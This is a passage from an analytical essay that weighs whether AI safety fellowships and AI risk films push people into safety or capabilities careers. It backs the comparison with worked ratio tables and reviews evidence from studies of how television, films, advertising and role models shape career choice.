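The 8 to 1 ratio also depends on how one classifies people who do safety work for companies that build advanced AI. According to MATS, alumni on those companies' safety teams generally described their work as alignment or control, though some also selected capabilities.

The job descriptions of the three alumni who ticked "capabilities" show how hard it is to separate capabilities work from safety work. MATS quotes one as working on the pretraining team at Anthropic. This is clearly capabilities work, because pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. The second worked on both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety.

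Some critics would count every job at these companies as capabilities work. The table shows how that would change the totals for 100 hypothetical alumni, of whom 80 work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 in neither.

| Share of the 80 who work at AI companies | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reclassified | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| A quarter | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 |
| Half | 40 | 50 | 0.8 to 1 |

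If 35 of the 80 worked at AI companies, the two sides would be equal. The only published clue to the real number is the 2025 alumni survey. Summed across cohorts, the table in MATS's analysis shows about 86 of 106 respondents working at a leading AI company, with at least 81 of those also counted as working at a safety organisation. It is hard to believe that four in five alumni work at these companies, but even a much lower share would change the ratio a lot. A reader of the comparison of nine fellowships said the biggest unanswered question about fellowships is how many fellows work at such companies and in what roles.

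The critics' best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make models do what people want, but it also made models far more useful and helped turn them into products like ChatGPT. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compares it to steering an aeroplane. Once passengers trust the plane to land where they want, more of them get on, and the makers have a reason to build faster engines. He is evenly split on whether RLHF sped up AI unnecessarily, because he thinks someone else would soon have developed it.

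A commenter on Bergal's essay worries that some research makes today's models behave well enough to sell but won't work on systems much more intelligent than people. Such research may mostly do harm if it lets companies move faster. The commenter used to believe this more strongly and knows people who still do.

Kidd says he can't see how anyone could do useful safety research without some effect on capabilities, except in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff. But he doesn't think all safety researchers need to work at the leading companies. Much research into how models work internally can use older or smaller models, while research on supervising models stronger than their supervisors benefits more from the newest ones.

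Counting every job at an AI company as capabilities work seems too harsh. Someone who checks a model for signs of deception probably does less to make it powerful than someone who trains it, even if they work for the same company. But critics are right that the company's incentives also affect what its safety staff work on, and a count by job title can't capture that.

### Ratios and speed

Another commenter on the essay used made-up numbers to argue that a programme can do good even if half its recruits go into capabilities work. The commenter supposed there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS added 500 to each group, there would be 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1.

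Whether this is an improvement depends on what the world is short of. Suppose that dangerous AI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work to build. The amount of safety work people finish before then is:

safety researcher-years = safety researchers × (100,000 ÷ capabilities researchers)

| | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
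|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recruitment | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 500 join each side | 10,500 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 900 join capabilities, 100 join safety | 10,900 | 1,100 | 9.2 | 10,100 |

On these assumptions, the ratio is exactly the right measure if only the total amount of safety research matters. Adding 500 people to each side raises that total by 43%. But it also makes AI arrive nearly six months sooner, and having more researchers doesn't make up for the lost time if the world needs it for other things. Legislators can't pass a law or negotiate a treaty faster just because there are more safety researchers, and some research has to happen in sequence.

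The last row shows how lenient the ratio test is. Nine in ten recruits go into capabilities work and AI arrives ten months sooner, yet the ratio still improves slightly. With 10 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher at the start, any programme that sends more than 1 in 11 of its recruits into safety will pass.

The example probably exaggerates how much time would be lost. Progress in AI also depends on chips and money, so 5% more researchers would speed it up by less than 5%. If dangerous AI were two years away instead of ten, the 500 recruits would bring it forward by at most about five weeks.

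### How many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets

Kidd has estimated the trade-off at least twice. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical MATS researcher working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which it considered irrelevant, and that safety has more easy problems left. In a comment on Bergal's essay, Kidd raises his estimate to about 100, though he says 10 "isn't crazy".

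He doesn't show how he got to 100. The ratio test would produce that number only if there were about 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. Kidd puts the safety field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so there would have to be 200,000 to 400,000 people making AI more powerful. There might be that many if you count everyone who works in machine learning, but most of them do little to bring dangerous AI closer. His estimate is best read as an experienced person's guess.

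For MATS, the exact ratio hardly matters. With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the fellowship does more good than harm as long as each safety researcher offsets more than an eighth of the harm a capabilities researcher does. Only someone who thinks safety research is nearly worthless, or harmful, would conclude that MATS does harm overall. Habryka, for example, thinks most current alignment research is useless.

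The estimates also compare typical researchers, while the argument about DeepMind and OpenAI concerns a few very unusual people. If talent is as concentrated as advocates of targeted recruitment believe, the harm may be too, and one founder of a leading AI company could have more effect than hundreds of ordinary recruits to safety or capabilities work.

### From a fellowship to a film's audience

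A film's audience could have a far worse ratio than 8 to 1, because anyone can watch a film on YouTube, while MATS works hard to keep out people who mainly want to build AI. MATS says that in 2023 it advertised mostly through safety and effective altruism channels, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, expected them to know the material of an introductory safety course, and paid much less than an industry internship.

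Most MATS fellows were graduate students in technical subjects, and MATS believes that most would have worked in AI anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 21% mentioned a technology company that doesn't work on alignment, so the fellowship may have taken some people away from capabilities work. But one respondent to the 2024 survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better.

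A film is more likely to reach people who had no plans to work in AI. If Dunja had found the *AI 2027* film more thrilling than frightening, she could have looked for work at AI companies, where her experience of testing software would have been useful and where she would have found many more vacancies than in AI safety.

The 8 to 1 ratio also leaves out rejected applicants. MATS rejected 2,077 people for its summer 2026 fellowship. Kidd says the best option for many rejected applicants seems to be a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company, where they can build their skills. If 5% of the 2,077 ended up in capabilities jobs they would never have considered without AI risk media, that would be 104 people, slightly more than the 101 fellows who would work in safety if 80% of the cohort did. The 5% is invented, and many of these applicants may have been heading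 for such jobs anyway, but the example shows that a ratio based on fellows is weak evidence about applicants as a whole.

No producer of AI risk media seems to have published figures on how many of its readers or viewers went into capabilities work. Without them, one can only ask how bad the figures would have to be. If one view in 100,000 of the *AI 2027* film led to a new safety career, the film would account for 89 safety workers:

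| Capabilities researchers offset by one safety researcher | New capabilities careers that would cancel out the 89 | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 890 | 1 view in 10,000 |
| 100 | 8,900 | 1 view in 1,000 |

Even the lower rate seems high for people who would not otherwise have gone into AI, because so many other things now draw people to the industry. But if safety careers are ten times rarer than assumed here, the numbers in the last two columns become ten times easier to reach.

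The best people to ask would be staff at AI companies. Researchers could survey capabilities teams about what first interested them in AI and whether they would have joined the industry anyway. BlueDot could also record capabilities jobs when it looks up former applicants, including those it rejected. Either study could show whether ordinary viewers and readers often end up building AI, but it would probably miss the rare reader who goes on to found a company.

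## Popular media and career choice in other fields

Films and television series have portrayed scientists, pilots, lawyers and cooks as heroes. Far more people enter those occupations each year than enter AI safety, which makes it easier to test whether popular media changes careers. The evidence ranges from people's memories to controlled experiments. The most famous examples have the weakest support, but the best studies of media do find a modest effect.

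### What scientists and fans remember

In *Eyeballs in the Fridge* (2009), Adam Maltese and Robert Tai analysed interviews with scientists and graduate students in physics and chemistry about what first interested them in science. Of those interviewed, 65% said their interest began before middle school, which American children start at about 11. Women were more likely than men to credit something that happened at school. Most men described activities they had started themselves, and Education Week's *Education Report Roundup* (2010) gives home experiments and reading science fiction as examples.

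Sources differ on how many people the study interviewed. The abstract gives 116, a press release from the University of Virginia (2010) gives 76, and King's College London's *First sources of scientists' and graduate students' interest in science* (2011), which appears to summarise the same work, gives 85. The press release may have given the number of people whose interest began early as the whole sample, since 76 is about 65% of 116. King's College London attributes 45% of first interests to the person's own curiosity, 40% to school and other education, and 15% to family. Its breakdown has no separate category for books or television, so these figures can't show how often media mattered. The interviews also left out people who read the same science fiction but went into other careers.

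A better-known claim is that Dana Scully, the doctor who investigates paranormal cases in the television series *The X-Files*, drew women into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Commentators had been making this claim for two decades when the Geena Davis Institute studied it. The institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2024) reports on a February 2018 online survey of 2,021 American women aged 25 or over. 21st Century Fox, whose network had broadcast the series, sponsored the study as one of the institute's partners and stood to gain from a flattering result.

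The women had volunteered to take part. The organisers deliberately included extra viewers of the series and extra women with STEM jobs, then weighted the answers to correct for this. Of the women who worked in STEM, 63% said Scully had served as their role model. The survey also compared women who had seen at least eight episodes with those who had seen fewer or none:

| | Eight or more episodes | Fewer or none |
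|---|---|---|
| Had considered working in STEM | 40% | 28% |
| Had studied STEM | 28% | 22% |
| Had worked in STEM | 24% | 16% |
| Strongly agreed they would choose STEM if they could start again | 27% | 17% |

The institute says its findings confirm the Scully effect, but a woman who already likes science is more likely to watch a series about a scientist. The published results also don't separate women who watched before choosing a degree from those who watched afterwards. Since 71% of respondents were 40 or older, most were at least 15 when the series began in 1993, and a woman of 50 would have been about 25. The last row of the table suggests some regular viewers admired science without entering it.

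The weighting is also puzzling. According to the institute, about 1% of American women work in a STEM profession, yet 16% of the less frequent viewers had worked in STEM. Either the survey used a much broader definition, or the weights didn't fully correct for the extra STEM workers in the sample.

Surveying students avoids the problem of surveying fans. *The Impact of Television Programmes on Teenage Career Aspirations* (Di Pietro, 2016) reviews studies in which 11% of 105 Spanish medical students believed television had influenced their choice, and about 22% of 495 nursing students in North Carolina believed the same of television and other media. These are substantial minorities, but the surveys relied on students' memories and don't show how many would have chosen the same course anyway.

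### Forensic courses, law schools and *Top Gun*

Enrolment figures don't depend on memory, but it is often hard to tell what caused them to change. The crime drama *CSI*, which began in 2000, often gets the credit for a boom in forensic science. Di Pietro collects the usual figures:

- At West Virginia University, the forensic programme had 4 graduates in 2000 and more than 500 students in 2006.
- Michigan State University's graduate programme received 60 applications in 1994 and 147 less than ten years later.
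- British universities offered 2 forensic degree courses in 1990 and 285 in 2009.

The West Virginia comparison is between graduates and students, which exaggerates the growth. The other two comparisons start years before *CSI* first aired, so some of the increase may have happened before the show. Trials may also have used forensic science more over the same period, which would have given students a good reason to study it even if they had never watched *CSI*.

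Something similar happened with *L.A. Law*, a series that made the legal profession look glamorous. Applications to American law schools rose in the late 1980s, when it was a hit, and fell at the start of the 1990s. Di Pietro mentions a poor job market for young lawyers and the cancellation of the series as possible reasons, but the cancellation can't explain the fall because the series ran until 1994.

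The most repeated claim is that the 1986 film *Top Gun* increased US Navy recruitment by 500%. In *Maverick Top Gun stat turns out to be a real goose*, Summers (2022) traced the figure to a 2004 book by David Robb about the Pentagon's influence on films. Robb attributed it to the Navy without a reference and applied it only to young men who wanted to become naval aviators. Later articles applied it to the whole Navy. FLYING's *U.S. Navy, Air Force Banking On Top Gun* (2022) repeats another version, about interest in flight training.

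According to official figures, Navy enlistments rose by 8.3%, from 87,593 in the 1985 fiscal year to 94,878 in the 1986 fiscal year. They then fell by 2.1% in the first full year after *Top Gun* came out. The film was probably not responsible for all of the 8.3% rise, because the 1986 fiscal year began in October 1985 and the film came out in May 1986, so it could have affected less than five of the twelve months. The number of trained naval aviators rose by 14% over four years. Summers found no figures for applications to become one, so interest may still have increased somewhat.

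A senior recruiting officer said in 1986 that *Top Gun* had led to fewer refusals, but that recruiters still had to "make the phone calls and wear out the shoe leather". Thomas Novelly repeats the remark in *'Top Gun' Boosted Recruiting and Brought the Tailhook Scandal* (2022), and notes that the Navy does not survey its members on whether a film influenced them. He also quotes Brian Ferguson, a Navy pilot who says the film led him to his career. Ferguson may well be right about himself, but his story, much like the career stories people tell about AI safety books, doesn't show how many recruits the film added overall.

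The sequel, *Top Gun: Maverick*, came out in May 2022. Navy Recruiting Command (2022) reports that the Navy enlisted 33,442 active-duty sailors that fiscal year, just above its goal of 33,400. *In Latest Recruiting Bad News, the Navy Was 7,000 Sailors Short* (2023) reports that it enlisted 30,236 the next year, nearly 10% fewer, and missed its goal by 7,464. The number of new active-duty officers, who include pilots, fell from 2,298 to 2,080. The Navy had blamed an unusually competitive job market for its difficulties in 2022, so the film may have prevented an even larger fall. But anyone who credits the first film with the rise in 1986 has as much reason to blame the sequel for the fall in 2023.

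The original *Top Gun* may also have affected how recruits behaved after they joined. After officers sexually assaulted people at the Navy's 1991 Tailhook conference, investigators said the film had given junior officers mistaken ideas of what the service expected of them. A film that attracts people to a job also shapes their expectations of it, which employers may have to correct.

### Television audiences in Italy and East Germany

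Di Pietro's own research on the Italian version of *MasterChef*, a contest for amateur cooks, improves on evidence from national trends by comparing regions. Italian pupils choose an upper secondary school at about 14, and future chefs usually choose a hospitality and catering school. The share of pupils choosing one rose from 7.5% in 2011/12 to 8.7% in 2014/15, as the programme's audience grew.

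Di Pietro used data from 18 of Italy's 20 regions over the first four seasons, which gives 72 observations. In simplified form, the model is:

share choosing a catering school = *b* × share of the television audience watching *MasterChef* + local job prospects + permanent regional differences

The term for permanent differences keeps regions where catering has always been popular, such as those with many hotels, from distorting the result. One version also lets each region have its own trend over time. Di Pietro estimates *b* at between 0.25 and 0.35, so a one-point rise in the programme's audience went with a rise of 0.25 to 0.35 points in the share choosing a catering school.

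Di Pietro illustrates this with 19,005 extra viewers in 2015, which would mean between 116 and 162 extra applicants, or one for every 117 to 164 viewers. That rate would be very high for a film about AI, but the comparison is misleading because *MasterChef* ran for months and more people watched some of it than were watching at any one moment. Every Italian pupil also has to choose a school, while very few people who click on a YouTube film are about to choose a career.

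The estimate is also uncertain. The version with regional trends has a standard error of 0.184, so if its estimate is the 0.35 at the top of Di Pietro's range, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Audience size also did not vary randomly across regions. If cooking became fashionable faster in some regions than in others, those regions could have had both more viewers and more catering students, even if the programme led nobody to enrol.

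East Germany provides a better test, because terrain determined who could watch West German public television. From the 1960s, most East German regions could receive it, but a few couldn't. The East German state had banned nearly all private business, and its schools taught that entrepreneurs exploited workers. West German programmes presented independence and initiative as admirable. After reunification in 1990, people in both groups of regions could start companies.

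Slavtchev and Wyrwich (2021) found in *TV and Entrepreneurship* that, from 1993 to 2016, regions that had received West German television had over 10% more new businesses per working-age resident than similar regions that had not. In its release *TV boosts entrepreneurial identity*, the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH) put the difference at 9 to 10%.

Other results support the idea that television caused the difference. In 1990, before the new businesses existed, people in regions with the signal placed more value on independence. The effect on starting a business was largest among people who could watch when they were young and were at a suitable age to start one after reunification. People born in 1985 or later, who had seen little or none of the television themselves, were also more likely to want their own business if their parents had lived where it was available.

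Slavtchev and Wyrwich's study is the best evidence here that broadcast media can change what people do for a living. Regions with and without the West German television signal might still have differed in other ways that affected business, although Slavtchev and Wyrwich ran many checks for this. Their result also concerns the whole output of West German public television over as much as three decades, so it can't show what a single film or series would achieve.

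### Advertisements and recruiters

The US military has directly compared advertising with personal contact, which nobody seems to have done for AI safety. *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* describes a one-year trial, part of a project begun in 1978, in which researchers varied the number of recruiters and the amount of advertising. More recruiters brought in more sailors, and recruiters' effectiveness depended on how long they had been in the job. Only some kinds of advertising worked. The Navy's efforts also increased total enlistment across the services, so the Navy wasn't just taking recruits from the Army.

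In a larger trial in 1983–84, the Department of Defense set different advertising budgets in 72 media markets (Carroll 1987, *DoD Advertising Mix Test*). Researchers had sorted the markets into groups with similar populations, unemployment and past enlistment. In one group of 14 markets, the department cut total recruitment advertising by about 40%. Those markets produced as many applicants and enlistments as the comparison markets, and occasionally more. The department later decided to reduce its advertising budget by 25%.

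Carroll cautions that the trial lasted only one year, so it could have missed a slow decline in interest, and that the department had cut the planned nine combinations of budgets to four. Carroll adds that recruiters may have worked harder where they had less advertising. Carroll had no measure of their effort, but young people in the lowest-budget markets did report more contact with recruiters. If recruiters were making up for the missing advertisements, the trial would understate the effect of advertising.

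A later reanalysis of the same data found that advertising had a modest positive effect, according to the National Academies' *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources*. Across the many other studies the review compares, 10% more recruiters brought in about 5.5% more well-qualified recruits on average. In one study of the Navy, doubling advertising brought in about 5% more, which implies roughly 0.5% more for a 10% increase in advertising.

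Recruiters therefore look about ten times as effective as advertisements if one ignores cost. But the Navy spent so little on advertising in the 1980s that a 10% increase was cheap, and according to the review, advertising was cost-effective compared with recruiters. AI risk films could likewise be cost-effective compared with fellowships.

The review also describes research suggesting that advertising has no effect below a minimum level of spending and no additional effect above a maximum. The same may be true of films, but the comparison is limited because a recruitment advertisement offers a specific job with an employer who wants thousands of people.

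### Visits from women scientists

The most convincing experiment on career choice tested visits by women scientists to French high schools, rather than films or advertisements (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023, *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM*). *Do female role models reduce the gender gap in science*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the trial covered 20,000 students in the Paris region and that 56 scientists gave one-hour talks to randomly chosen classes.

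The visits raised the share of final-year girls who went on to selective, male-dominated science programmes from 11% to 14.5%, or about one extra girl for every 29 who had a visit. Classes were chosen for visits at random, so an existing interest in science can't explain the difference, though it might explain the results of the survey of *X-Files* viewers. The effect was concentrated among high-achieving girls, the kind of people advocates of targeted recruitment most want to reach.

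The trial supports the argument that personal contact can change careers, and shows that an hour of it can be enough. It doesn't show that a film would have had less effect. The girls could question the scientist they met, but they also learned that women like her exist and enjoy their work, which they could have learned from a recording. A trial that gave some classes the visit and others a film of the same scientist would test whether meeting her in person has a larger effect.

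Doing some of a field's work can also change which field people choose. A Swiss university required first-year students to write a research paper in business, economics or law. Too many wanted business, so the university assigned subjects by a rule unrelated to the students' characteristics. According to *Does Exposure to Economics Bring New Majors to the Field*, students assigned to economics were 2.7 percentage points more likely to major in it, an increase of about 18%. Writing a research paper is more like taking a BlueDot course than watching a film.

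### Applying this to a small field

AI risk films have an advantage over *MasterChef* and *Top Gun* because many viewers may not know that anyone is paid to work on AI risk, whereas everyone knows that cooks and sailors exist. Learning that a career exists could have a larger effect than seeing another glamorous portrayal of a familiar one. East Germany is the closest parallel, because television there showed a way of life that the state had suppressed. But the difference there was only about 10%, after far more viewing than any YouTube channel can expect.

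The programmes also showed an attractive person doing the job, which many AI risk films don't. Di Pietro thinks television works partly because viewers want to be like the people they see, and so do Slavtchev and Wyrwich. A film about an AI takeover may frighten viewers without showing them how an AI safety researcher spends the day. If its most impressive characters are the people building the AI, viewers may want to be like them instead.

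Timing was also favourable in several of these cases. Italian families were choosing schools while *MasterChef* was on air or soon after it ended, and the French girls were about to apply to university. Dunja was 27 and had a job when she saw the *AI 2027* film, and she had no application due that month. The effect may be much weaker on people who would first have to give something up, such as a job, than on people who are already about to decide.

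The number of jobs matters even more. Italian catering schools added places as demand grew, East Germans who started businesses didn't need anyone to hire them, and the Navy wanted tens of thousands of people a year. AI safety seems to add only about 230 to 440 posts a year. Even if a film attracted 10% more applicants, the field would hardly grow unless someone also funded more posts.

If the extra people did find jobs, though, a film that raised the number of entrants by 10% for a year would add 23 to 44 people to the field. Decades of West German television raised the number of new businesses by the same percentage. If the film cost $160,000, as the one about *AI 2027* did, each added person would cost about $3,600 to $7,000, less than BlueDot's 2022 course cost for each person it probably added. But nobody could detect the effect in the field's total size, because estimates of its normal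 growth range from 21% to 40% a year.
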